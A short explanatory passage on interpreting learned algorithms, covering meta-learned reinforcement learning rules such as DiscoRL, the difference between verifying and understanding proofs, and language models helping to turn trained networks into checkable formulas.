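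Many networks also cannot produce text. The Sokoban planner outputs moves, and DiscoRL's meta-network outputs instructions for updating an agent. If a language model could devise a rule as good as DiscoRL's, people would have a usable algorithm, but they would not know whether it was the network's algorithm or a different one with similar results. Little evidence so far shows which approach gives better rules. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such algorithms.

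People can verify a proof without understanding it, but learned weights don't automatically provide intuition either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult proof as a student. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". Gasarch writes that most of the papers in OpenAI's collection were hard to read even for experts. A proof can be rewritten, though, and Fortnow found that Claude explained some of the results better than the original papers did. Plots of the learned penalty gave Lu and colleagues two ideas they could name and reuse, mainly because they had restricted the function to two inputs before training it.

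Language models could also help interpret these networks, because a program can check the results of simplifying a network, recording its activity and proposing a formula. DiscoRL's rule would be a good candidate, because researchers could compare a proposed formula's updates directly with the network's, then train new agents with the formula to see whether it works as well as the network does.
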